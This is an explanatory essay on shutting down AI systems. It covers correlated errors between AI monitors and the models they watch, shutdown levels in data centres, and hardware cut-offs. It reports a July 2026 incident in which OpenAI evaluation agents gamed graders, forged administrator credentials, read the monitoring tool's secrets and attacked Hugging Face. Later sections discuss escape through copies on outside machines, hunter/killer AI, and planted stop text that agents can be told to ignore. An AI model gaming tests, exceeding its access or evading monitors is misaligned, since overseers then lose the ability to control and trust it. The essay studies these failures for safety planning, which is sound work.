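The comparison with random choice probably makes the models look more alike than they are, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would choose them too. But the differences between pairs are still informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a company that bought both would have gained almost no diversity. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

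Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement between models, correcting for accuracy because two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. They took the agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided by the largest possible excess. Zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Among 130 models, this measure rose with capability, even though they compared only models from different developers.

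Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards an AI that resembled it. The researchers caution that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the leniency.

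The models in both studies are old, but two papers from 2026 report similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes a panel of nine models from seven families whose combined votes were equivalent to only about two or three independent votes. The panel did no better than its best single member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, against 91% for the best model alone. For 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, which let them outvote the ones that were right.

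It is not clear how a company should choose a monitor whose errors differ from those of the model it watches. Retraining the same base model from a different random starting point makes little difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges made this way, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Choosing a model from another family does not reliably help either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an auditor from a different family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. The second model helped most when its errors were measurably different, whatever its family. Available models may also not differ much, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports only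 modest diversity across models from 20 providers.

Suppose that two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100 and that their misses have a correlation of 0.24. The chance that both miss the same action is p² + 0.24 × p(1 − p), where p = 0.01, or about 0.0025. That is 25 times what it would be if the misses were independent, and more than twice the result of the beta-factor example.

That number is not a reliable estimate for a real monitor, because all these experiments measured mistakes on tests and marking tasks. An AI that breaks into a server may not be making that kind of mistake, and a monitor that would get the same law question wrong might still recognise the break-in. The results are most relevant when an AI does harm because it has misjudged a situation. A similar monitor may then misjudge it too and not report it. Comparing the two models' outputs may not expose the problem,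 because a self-consistent shared error produces no contradiction to find (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

### What an AI and its disabling system can share

An AI and its disabling system can fail together because their models are similar, or because they share ordinary infrastructure or people.

| Shared | How one cause can affect both |
|---|---|
| Training data | The same false belief leads the AI to act wrongly and an AI monitor to approve |
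| Base model | An input that misleads the AI also misleads a monitor built from the same model |
| Cloud provider | An outage takes down the stop controls while copies of the AI keep running elsewhere |
| Login system | Whoever takes it over, including the AI, can lock out the people who would stop it |
| Network | A fault or blockage stops both the alarm and the order to stop |
| Staff | The people who misunderstood what the AI was doing also decide whether to stop it |

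A shared dependency is dangerous when a problem with it can disable the safeguard but leave the AI running. If the AI and its disabling system share a power supply, a power failure stops both. A shared login system is therefore usually worse than a shared power supply. The forged administrator credentials in the July incident at OpenAI show that an AI can exploit such a system.

Some shared dependencies are much easier to separate than others. A company can buy separate accounts, network lines and cloud services at a known price. Training data is harder to separate, because developers draw heavily on the same public text and a customer usually can't inspect what went into a model. The easiest way to avoid a shared blind spot is to make one safeguard something other than a language model, such as a meter that checks network traffic against a fixed limit. But the meter would not detect harm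 that keeps traffic below that limit.

The AI can also be the shared cause, by interfering with both safeguards at once. A β estimated from accidental failures would not account for such interference.

### What diversity costs

Every additional version of a program needs its own programmers and its own tests. Littlewood and colleagues note that some other costs rise more slowly, since all the versions can share one set of requirements. They also note that coordinating the teams adds costs. They describe an experiment in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone. Whether the second version was worth the money depends on how much the same money would have improved a single version.

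Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to guard against shared faults by having separate teams write different versions of the same software. Airbus did this for the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps them catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would share. Both companies used more than one kind of processor.

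Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may lack the diversity that was the reason for having several. Engineers could instead force the versions to differ, for example by requiring different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. In theory, two such versions could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues describe the mathematics of this, but a designer would need to know in advance which inputs are hard for each method.

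Diversity lowers β but does not bring it to zero. If it cut the shared part from a tenth of failures to a fiftieth, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together with a probability of about 0.0003. That is much lower than the 0.00108 when a tenth of failures are shared, but still three times the probability if the safeguards were fully independent. Both safeguards must also still recognise the same emergency, as the two CANDU systems must. Adding more guards can even create new dangers, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued about nuclear security.

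A company also cannot easily prove that it has removed whatever its two disabling systems share. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. The company can test both systems together and list what they have in common, but if it claims a one-in-a-million chance that both will fail, that figure will rest mostly on assumptions.

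## Stopping an AI that runs in data centres

An AI in a data centre needs accounts to act through, a service that runs the model, a software environment to work in, a network, chips and electricity. Its operator can stop it, or at least isolate it, by removing any one of these. Feldgoise and colleagues call each of these an intervention level. They suggest that anyone ordering a shutdown should first ask where the problem comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention.

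| Level | Who usually holds the control | What else stops | Can the AI reach the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | Whoever issued them, often several companies | Anything else that uses the same login | Yes, if it gains administrator rights |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Often every customer of that model | Hard for a customer's agent, easier for an AI working inside the developer |
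| Software environment | Whoever runs the agent | Other tasks in the same environment | Yes, if it breaks out of its isolation |
| Network | The data-centre operator or cloud provider | Anything from one address to a whole site | It may find a route that the block does not cover |
| Chip | The data-centre operator | Whatever else runs on that chip | Perhaps through management software, but not if someone unplugs the chip |
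| Building power | The building's owner or the electricity company | Every customer in the building | Not if the breaker works only by hand |

Account and software controls can be precise, but an AI may learn to change them. A hand-operated breaker is out of the AI's reach but also cuts power to everyone else in the building. Chip-level controls fall in between, since an operator can disconnect one chip or thousands. Some researchers want chips that run only while they have a valid licence.

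Shutting off the model service can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, released days earlier, and the order also affected Mythos 5. According to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which were foreign.

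A company that deploys an AI may hold few of these controls. If it rents the model from a developer and the servers from a cloud provider, it can revoke its own accounts and shut down its own software, but it has to ask others to do the rest. It needs to know in advance whom to call and whether they will act on a weekend. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking an account or address may be enough to stop a malicious customer. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions, and more organisations have to coordinate.

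### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many of the agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and their search for answers and for clues about the grading led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, although people had first believed it was only one or two.

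OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but it twice detected serious trouble and decided that the testing could go on. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using their improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service that hosted the board, but OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

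Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's later timeline, dates the agents' entry into its production systems to Saturday, July 11, and the end of their access to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

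To end the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It may also have been lucky. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' activity had already dropped on July 12, partly because many of their runs had ended.

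OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 it detected unusual account activity inside its own research infrastructure. Responders linked this activity to the breach on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

| From | To | Time |
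|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access, July 8 | OpenAI's alarm, July 19 | 11.5 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, July 11 | Hugging Face cuts their access, July 13 | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's alarm, 12:03 UTC on July 19 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI begins stopping the runs, July 19 | OpenAI shuts down the last version it found of the research model's family, July 29 | 10 days |

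During the five and a half hours after the alarm, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials. But an agent could have tried using them to silence the next alarm, so the tool was less independent of the agents than it looked.

Besides ending the runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. OpenAI also blocked new ExploitGym runs. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked away. OpenAI believed for several days that it had stopped every version, until staff found another one, with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

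OpenAI stopped the agents, but the agents don't seem to have resisted. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated graders but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Its responders were also working in an environment where agents had held administrator rights, and OpenAI has not said whether the responders had a separate way to send the stop command. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the same controls would stop an AI that was trying to keep running.

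### Refused by the models they asked for help

Hugging Face's defenders had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and wanted a language model to go through it. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, this happened because the filters cannot distinguish an attacker from someone responding to an attack. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that the models were Anthropic's.

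Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The refusal came after the alarm had gone off, and it affected the work of finding out what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. A company needs this information to decide what to shut down and, later, to check that it has shut down everything. Hugging Face does not oppose safety filters on commercial models, but it advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

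### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring, which has several stages. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have a further 30 minutes from the page to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

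A pause could therefore come an hour after the system first detected the problem. That would be a great improvement on July, but the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions over about five days, or about 150 an hour.

OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its "end goal", which means that it did not have this in August. It is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. It is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of task or agent.

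By then Anthropic was already using a narrower automatic stop. It had begun reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. That same day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have accessed the internet and stopped all such evaluations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the tests had continued for about three months afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it then deployed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

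In October Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around restrictions there. This measure leaves the AI running but removes one of its means of acting, so it does not depend on catching each bad action. But it covers only the tests, and the incidents had also happened in internal use. It also works only if the agents have no other route to the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a shared service.

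The responses differ in which of the five steps they keep separate from the AI.

| Response | Detect | Decide | Send and act | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Separate: its own monitoring | Separate: its staff, with a model on its own servers | Partly shared: the agents had administrator access to some clusters | Separate: its staff and outside specialists |
| OpenAI, July | Partly shared: the agents obtained the monitoring tool's credentials | Separate: its staff | Unclear: the agents had taken over a cluster | Separate, but it missed one version of the model |
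| OpenAI's new monitoring | Partly shared: it relies in part on reasoning that the agents write | Separate: staff for now, automatic rules later | Unclear: some tools are still in development | Not described |
| Anthropic's classifier | Separate, unless it has the same blind spots as Claude | Separate: automatic | Separate: it blocks the action before it runs | Partly: a person gets an alert |
| Anthropic's web suspension | Not needed once access is off | Separate: its staff | Separate, if no other route exists | Not described |

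Both companies have published more about detecting trouble than about how the order to stop reaches its target. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that models may attack the control environment and calls for several independent safeguards at each stage. It plans network firewalls that a compromised workload cannot change. It has not promised the same protection for the new shutdown tools, although an agent that gained administrator access would have the most reason to interfere with those.

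Automation also suits some emergencies better than others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, because breaking the link between them ends the trouble. An AI that is deliberately undermining human control can adapt to a fixed rule, so for that case the paper proposes a planned series of escalating measures, with people authorising each one. The July agents do not fit either group neatly, since they knowingly got around controls, but to pass a test.

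### Cut-offs the AI cannot reprogram

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a design for containing an AI that may be actively malicious, puts much more of the stopping mechanism in hardware. It builds on a hypervisor, the layer of software that normally divides a computer among several users and controls what each can reach. It adds a separate control console, with its own wiring to the processors that run the hypervisor, and physical switches that the console can operate.

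The design has six levels of isolation. At the lowest level, the model runs normally within its restrictions. At the next level, the hypervisor limits the model's inputs and outputs or records more of what it does. Higher levels use the physical switches, including those on the network cables and power lines for offline isolation. The highest level destroys the machines and the equipment around them.

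Seven administrators vote on changes under rules that favour safety, so a model that has persuaded a few of them should not be able to free itself. The console and the hypervisor also exchange a regular signal, known as a heartbeat. If either stops receiving it, the system automatically goes into offline isolation, so an AI that cut the line to the console would shut itself off.

The design keeps the sending and acting steps well separated from the AI, and the administrators decide as a group. Detection is closer to the AI, because the misbehaviour detector is part of the hypervisor's software. If the detector misses a problem, the switches may go unused unless an administrator notices it. The heartbeat also makes unwanted trips more likely, since a faulty cable would take a healthy AI offline. The destructive last level has the same weakness as the boron dust in the old British reactors,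 so the reversible cut-offs before it matter more.

In July, OpenAI's agents benefited from the fact that so many of the controls around them were software on connected machines. Physical switches remove that advantage, but someone has to build and maintain them at every site where the AI runs. A company that rents its computing power can't install a switch on someone else's power line, so it can only ask the provider for one.

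### When something depends on the AI

A working shutdown switch is no use if people are too afraid to use it. Carlucci and colleagues use STPA, a hazard analysis method that studies how the parts of an organisation control one another. An analyst can write a safety requirement by stating the opposite of a hazard. For example, if the hazard is that people cannot stop an AI in time because something else depends on it, the requirement is that no dependency may block an emergency shutdown.

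The most obvious dependency is work that only the AI can do. OpenAI could stop its July evaluations without affecting any customer, but the security work that followed included a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and OpenAI says the changes have brought great cost and delay. A hospital or a bank that had handed daily operations to an AI would find the same decision much harder. Gruetzemacher describes one form of loss of control as people depending on AI so much that they can no longer agree to shut it off. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing for the outage, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable.

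The people stopping the AI also depend on services that can fail them. Hugging Face first tried to do its analysis through a supplier, whose filters blocked it. A stop team may also need the company's usual login page, its chat service or a cloud provider's support line, and the emergency could take down any of these. An organisation can find such dependencies by rehearsing a shutdown with each of them switched off.

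A stop team may soon depend on AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. In July it locked away an entire family of research models. If its defenders had been running on that family, the same order would have shut them down during the response. To meet the STPA requirement, OpenAI would need defenders from another family, or people who could finish the response without AI defenders.

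### Copies on other people's machines

All these controls assume that the AI is running somewhere the organisation or its suppliers can reach. It was in July, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the runs on its own machines. Although the agents acted on other companies' computers, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that the agents copied a model there.

If an AI copied itself onto computers that its operator does not control, other people would control most of the levels in the first table. The operator could still revoke accounts it had issued, but turning off its own model service would not stop a copy that no longer used it. The operator would have to find the owners of the network connections, chips and power, perhaps in several countries, and persuade them to act. Confirming that every copy had stopped would be the hardest step, because the operator could not inspect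 machines it did not know about.

Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat so that people can safely turn systems back on. An AI that opposed its shutdown might leave dormant copies on many devices. If people restored the networks before finding those copies, the AI would be free to operate again.

Something like this happened on a small scale at OpenAI, though no model had been copied. On July 19, agents running a different research model came across material that earlier agents had left behind almost a week before, and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require the earlier agents to still be running.

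Cutting off unknown copies might require shutting down networks or power across a whole region. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment, and would accept damage on that scale only to prevent an existential catastrophe. RAND has studied global options such as shutting down the internet or deploying other software against the copies, but a company could not carry out most of these alone.

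## Using software to disable a runaway AI

An operator whose AI had copied itself onto other people's computers could try using software to disable it. Many large organisations already have red teams, which attack the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their tools for breaking into machines and taking over accounts might help. An organisation could reserve some of these tools in case its AI locks the ordinary administrators out. It has the right to use them on its own machines, but using them on anyone else's without permission would usually be a crime.

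Little is public about whether any AI company keeps software for disabling a runaway AI. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI and Anthropic described better monitoring, automatic blocks and tools for ending their own runs, none of which would work on an AI that had moved to someone else's computer. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and do more research on containment. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants, acting as a committee of the US National Security Council, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Outsiders can't infer much from companies' silence about software for disabling a runaway AI, because a company that had it would have good reason not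 to mention it. Thieves would want it, and an AI that read about it could prepare.

### Reaper and the Xerox worm

Programmers have written programs to stop other programs since the early 1970s. In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper to show that a running program could move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that could also copy itself, and then wrote Reaper to find and stop copies of Creeper. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson explains that a bug could have left such a program copying itself and moving from site to site forever. But Creeper never caused trouble, and Tomlinson wrote Reaper purely for the satisfaction of it.

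Reaper's task was easy because Creeper ran only on computers with the TENEX operating system, and the ARPANET had about 28 sites with one. The operators of those machines had agreed to install the software that let programs move between them, and Reaper used the same software, so it didn't need to break in. With so few machines, it could keep a list and detect when it had finished, unless the network became disconnected. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear malware from today's networks, Tomlinson thought about it for "about 45 seconds" and doubted that it was practical.

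Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory lost control of a "worm", a program that ran on several idle office computers at once and added a replacement whenever one dropped out. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they left a small worm running one night and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that it crashed each machine it reached and then searched for another. Some of the computers that could run the worm were in locked rooms, so nobody could reach them to switch it off.

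Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and prepared for it. They used an independent control program to send a stop command across the network to every worm, and all of them stopped. This left 100 dead machines around the building.

The control program was separate from the worm, but it could stop the worm only if the worm's own code received the message and acted on it, because these computers did not allow anyone to seize control of a running program over the network. The corruption must have left the code that handled the message intact. Otherwise, someone would have had to find keys to the locked rooms and stop the computers by hand.

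Shoch and Hupp also wrote a "worm watcher", a monitor that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a set limit. They noticed that splitting the network could make a worm grow, because each half would lose contact with the other and start new copies to replace it. When someone reconnected the network, there were too many copies.

### Welchia and PlugX

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows. About a week later an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, applied Microsoft's patch so that Blaster could not return, and then searched for more machines to repair (Schneier, 2003). Microsoft said the patching did not always work.

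Welchia was built to remove itself in 2004. Until then, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Decry Good Worm*, it could cause as many network problems as Blaster because its constant search for vulnerable machines used up bandwidth. Schneier (2008) wrote in *Benevolent Worms* that Welchia "just created havoc".

Schneier thinks self-spreading software is a problem whatever its purpose. A good way of distributing software lets people choose what they install, stop an installation halfway and remove the program afterwards. Each of those features makes a worm spread less effectively. Worms are also very hard to test. A fix that works on one office computer may break another, and by the time the author learns of the fault, the worm is beyond the author's control. An author can reduce that last problem by building in a stop message, as Xerox did, but only if the worm still responds to it.

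Seltzer points out in *Return of the Anti-Zombies* that fighting malware with malware is illegal and that nobody gave the volunteers who do it authority over other people's computers. Schneier recommends automatic updates for home users instead, even though they will sometimes break a machine and criminals will eventually find a way to abuse them.

The US government's removal of PlugX was much more careful. Hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had used this malware to control computers and steal data from them. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced that the FBI had deleted it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and Sekoia.io, a French security company, led the international operation. Sekoia.io had found a way to send infected machines commands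 that deleted this version of PlugX. The FBI tested the commands to make sure they worked without affecting the computers' legitimate functions or collecting their contents.

The FBI then needed a court's permission, since the owners typically didn't know their computers were infected. It obtained nine federal warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers. The Record reported that officials were able to delay public disclosure until January. Delaying disclosure would matter more against an AI that could read the news.

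ESET, a security company, has proposed that governments check any plan to deploy malicious code against the old objections to "good" viruses. The PlugX removal does well on that test. The FBI's commands did not spread by themselves, the FBI tested them first, and a court's authorization took the place of the owners' consent. But the operation was slow. The hackers had been breaking into computers since at least 2014, and the American part of the clean-up took more than four months.

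### What a runaway AI could deny its pursuers

| Clean-up | Target | Means of reaching it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | A demonstration program | Software that both programs used to move around | The operators' permission |
| Xerox's control program | A worm that the researchers had written | A stop message that the worm obeyed | The cooperation of the machines' users |
| Welchia | The Blaster worm | The Windows flaw that Blaster had used | None |
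| PlugX removal | One version of PlugX | Deletion commands that the FBI had tested | Nine US warrants |

None of these targets could respond to attempts to disable them. Blaster did not change after Welchia appeared, and the FBI could rely on commands it had tested in advance. An AI might notice that its copies were disappearing and change its behaviour. It could rewrite the software that runs the model or leave some copies dormant, and the pursuers' earlier tests would then no longer apply.

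The pursuers also need a vulnerability they can use to get into the AI's machines. Welchia patched the flaw it had used to get in so that Blaster could not follow, and an AI could do the same to keep its pursuers out. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) concedes in a footnote that one of the tools considered would work only if the AI had not already protected its machines in this way.

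Legal authority may be the hardest of the three to get in time. A US warrant does not cover a computer in Brazil, and a company can't obtain a warrant itself. The company would first have to learn that the AI was its own, which took OpenAI days in July, and then persuade a government to act.

A company has some advantages over the people who tried to remove Blaster. It has the model's weights, so it knows what the copies contain, at least at first, and it can rehearse against the same model. A large model also needs far more computing power than a worm, so fewer machines could run a copy. And the company could get permission beforehand by including consent to an emergency clean-up in its contracts with customers and cloud providers. Reaper could go wherever Creeper went because the operators had already agreed. But an AI trying to survive would have a strong incentive to use machines whose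 owners had not agreed to a clean-up.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's paper is the fullest published discussion of software built for this purpose. It considers an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to human well-being and the US government. It covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and excludes local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre. Two of its ideas are new kinds of software, both of which use narrow AI with limited or no autonomy.

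The first, digital vermin, would be programs that copy themselves onto the machines the runaway AI is using and consume computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. The idea comes from Edward Geist, Vermeer's colleague at RAND, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer compares releasing the vermin to introducing a pest into an ecosystem that another invader is taking over.

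Digital vermin would have to be good enough at hacking to get into new machines and stay there. They would also have to change themselves fast enough to keep competing with an AI that was trying to wipe them out. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume they could hack well enough, since the runaway AI would presumably have shown by then that software can, but is unsure whether they could change fast enough. Ideally the vermin would also contain a kill switch, so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer regards this as optional, because the AI might find and use the switch, and because recovery might have to wait if the danger were great enough.

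Leaving out the switch might make sense if the alternative were human extinction. Against a lesser threat, it would repeat Welchia's mistake on a larger scale. Welchia used up bandwidth as a side effect, but digital vermin would use up computing power on purpose, taking it from the AI and also from the hospital or bank that owned the infected machine. The vermin also would not remove the AI, so it could regain its computing power if people later cleared them out.

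A hunter/killer AI would go further and remove the runaway AI from each computer it had spread to. It too would need advanced hacking skills, and it would have to be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing power of its own. It would also have to stay under human control, or at least reliably share human aims.

Vermeer doubts that a hunter AI can be both strong enough and under control. The runaway AI acts without waiting for approval, so a hunter that has to ask permission, or that avoids damaging other people's systems, may be too slow to win. Giving the hunter the same freedom as its target would leave two powerful AIs loose on the world's computers, with people relying on the good intentions of one of them. Having another AI supervise the hunter might help, though Vermeer warns that this could hold the hunter back too much. The supervisor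 would also need supervision, as would each supervisor added after it.

A company in a hurry would probably build its hunter, the software meant to disable the runaway AI, from its most capable model. That could well be the same model that had run away, in which case the hunter would have little independence from its target.

### More computing power

The best argument for a hunter is that it might have far more computing power than the AI it was chasing. Vermeer points out that a runaway AI would have to gather resources from scattered devices and overcome each one's defences, while the defenders could give their hunter whole data centres. This advantage could make up for the constraints that keep the hunter under control, if more computing power makes an AI more capable in practice.

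Some invented numbers show how much a faster hunter could matter. Suppose the runaway AI starts with 1,000 copies and doubles them every day, and the hunter removes a fixed share after each doubling.

| Share removed each day | Copies after one day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,200 | The AI keeps growing |
| 50% | 1,000 | Neither side gains |
| 60% | 800 | The last copy goes after about a month |
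| 90% | 200 | The last copy goes after about five days |

The hunter loses at 40% and wins at 60%, so an advantage in computing power could be decisive even if it made the hunter only somewhat faster. But the table assumes that the hunter can find every copy. If ten dormant copies survived and became active after the hunter had stopped looking, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week. A hunter on the open internet would not have a list of machines like the one that showed when Reaper had finished.

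Having more computing power would not give defenders permission to enter someone's computer. They would also have the advantage in computing power only while they controlled the data centres. An AI that kept a cluster like the one that agents took over at OpenAI in July would not need to find computing power elsewhere.

Vermeer also assessed two blunter options. A global internet shutdown would be very difficult to carry out, would badly disrupt society and could at best contain the AI without removing it. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would require setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. It may not be viable, because its effect on the AI is highly uncertain and the collateral damage and risk of nuclear retaliation are so great.

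Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. The paper puts more weight on preventing a crisis and on planning for one in advance with other countries and companies. That seems right for a company too, because nobody has publicly shown that a hunter/killer AI works, and building one could create the danger it is meant to remove.

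### Text that asks an agent to stop

Text planted in web pages is another kind of software switch that already exists. Lee and colleagues' benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures how often such text stops an AI agent that someone is misusing. They gave agents 550 harmful requests, from collecting personal data to spreading misinformation, on websites built for testing. The agents ran on five language models, including Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2. The researchers placed the stopping text on the second page each agent visited.

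An agent counted as halted only if it stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before doing anything harmful. Lee and colleagues corrected for agents that refused the request before seeing the text, so the halt rates below cover only runs in which the agent saw it. They also ran 250 harmless tasks, all with GPT-5.2, to test how the same texts affected legitimate agents.

| Text on the page | Misused agents halted, on average | Legitimate tasks completed |
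|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.66% |
| Best method | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Second method | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Third method | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Fourth method | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best method halted 98.11% of the runs by an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images as well as read text. On average, though, it stopped agents in time in only 47.1% of runs, although some of the other agents did stop partway through. An industrial safety function has to work at least 90% of the time to reach even the lowest safety integrity level.

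The method was also poor at separating harmful agents from legitimate ones. Legitimate agents succeeded almost three-quarters less often with it than without it. At that rate of unwanted trips, a website that used the text on every page would come close to banning agents altogether. Lee and colleagues suggest using it only where misuse would do the most damage, such as on payment pages. That would limit the harm to legitimate agents but would not make the text more selective.

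In practice, the methods may well halt a smaller share of agents. Lee and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and method only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They also guaranteed that the agent received the text, which a real website cannot do. If only half of the misused agents saw the text, a method that halts 47.1% of those that see it would halt about 24% overall.

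A website's owner can install a switch of this kind without any access to the agent, which is useful if they have no other way to control it. But although the switch is outside the agent, it works only if the agent cooperates.

When the researchers gave agents standing instructions to ignore such signals, the best method's success rate fell to 16.4%. Anyone who sets up an agent to do harm can add an instruction like that. Success also varied by model. Averaged over all four methods, the texts halted 46.2% of runs with GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% with Google's Gemma4.

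Safety training explains part of the difference. The third method halted 73.45% of runs by a standard agent using GPT-5.2 but only 0.16% of runs by an agent whose model had been modified to remove its refusals. The best method still halted 39.47% of the modified agent's runs, so some texts can still halt a model that no longer refuses harmful work. The outcome depends on how the model tends to react, and an operator who has lost control of an AI can't count on that.

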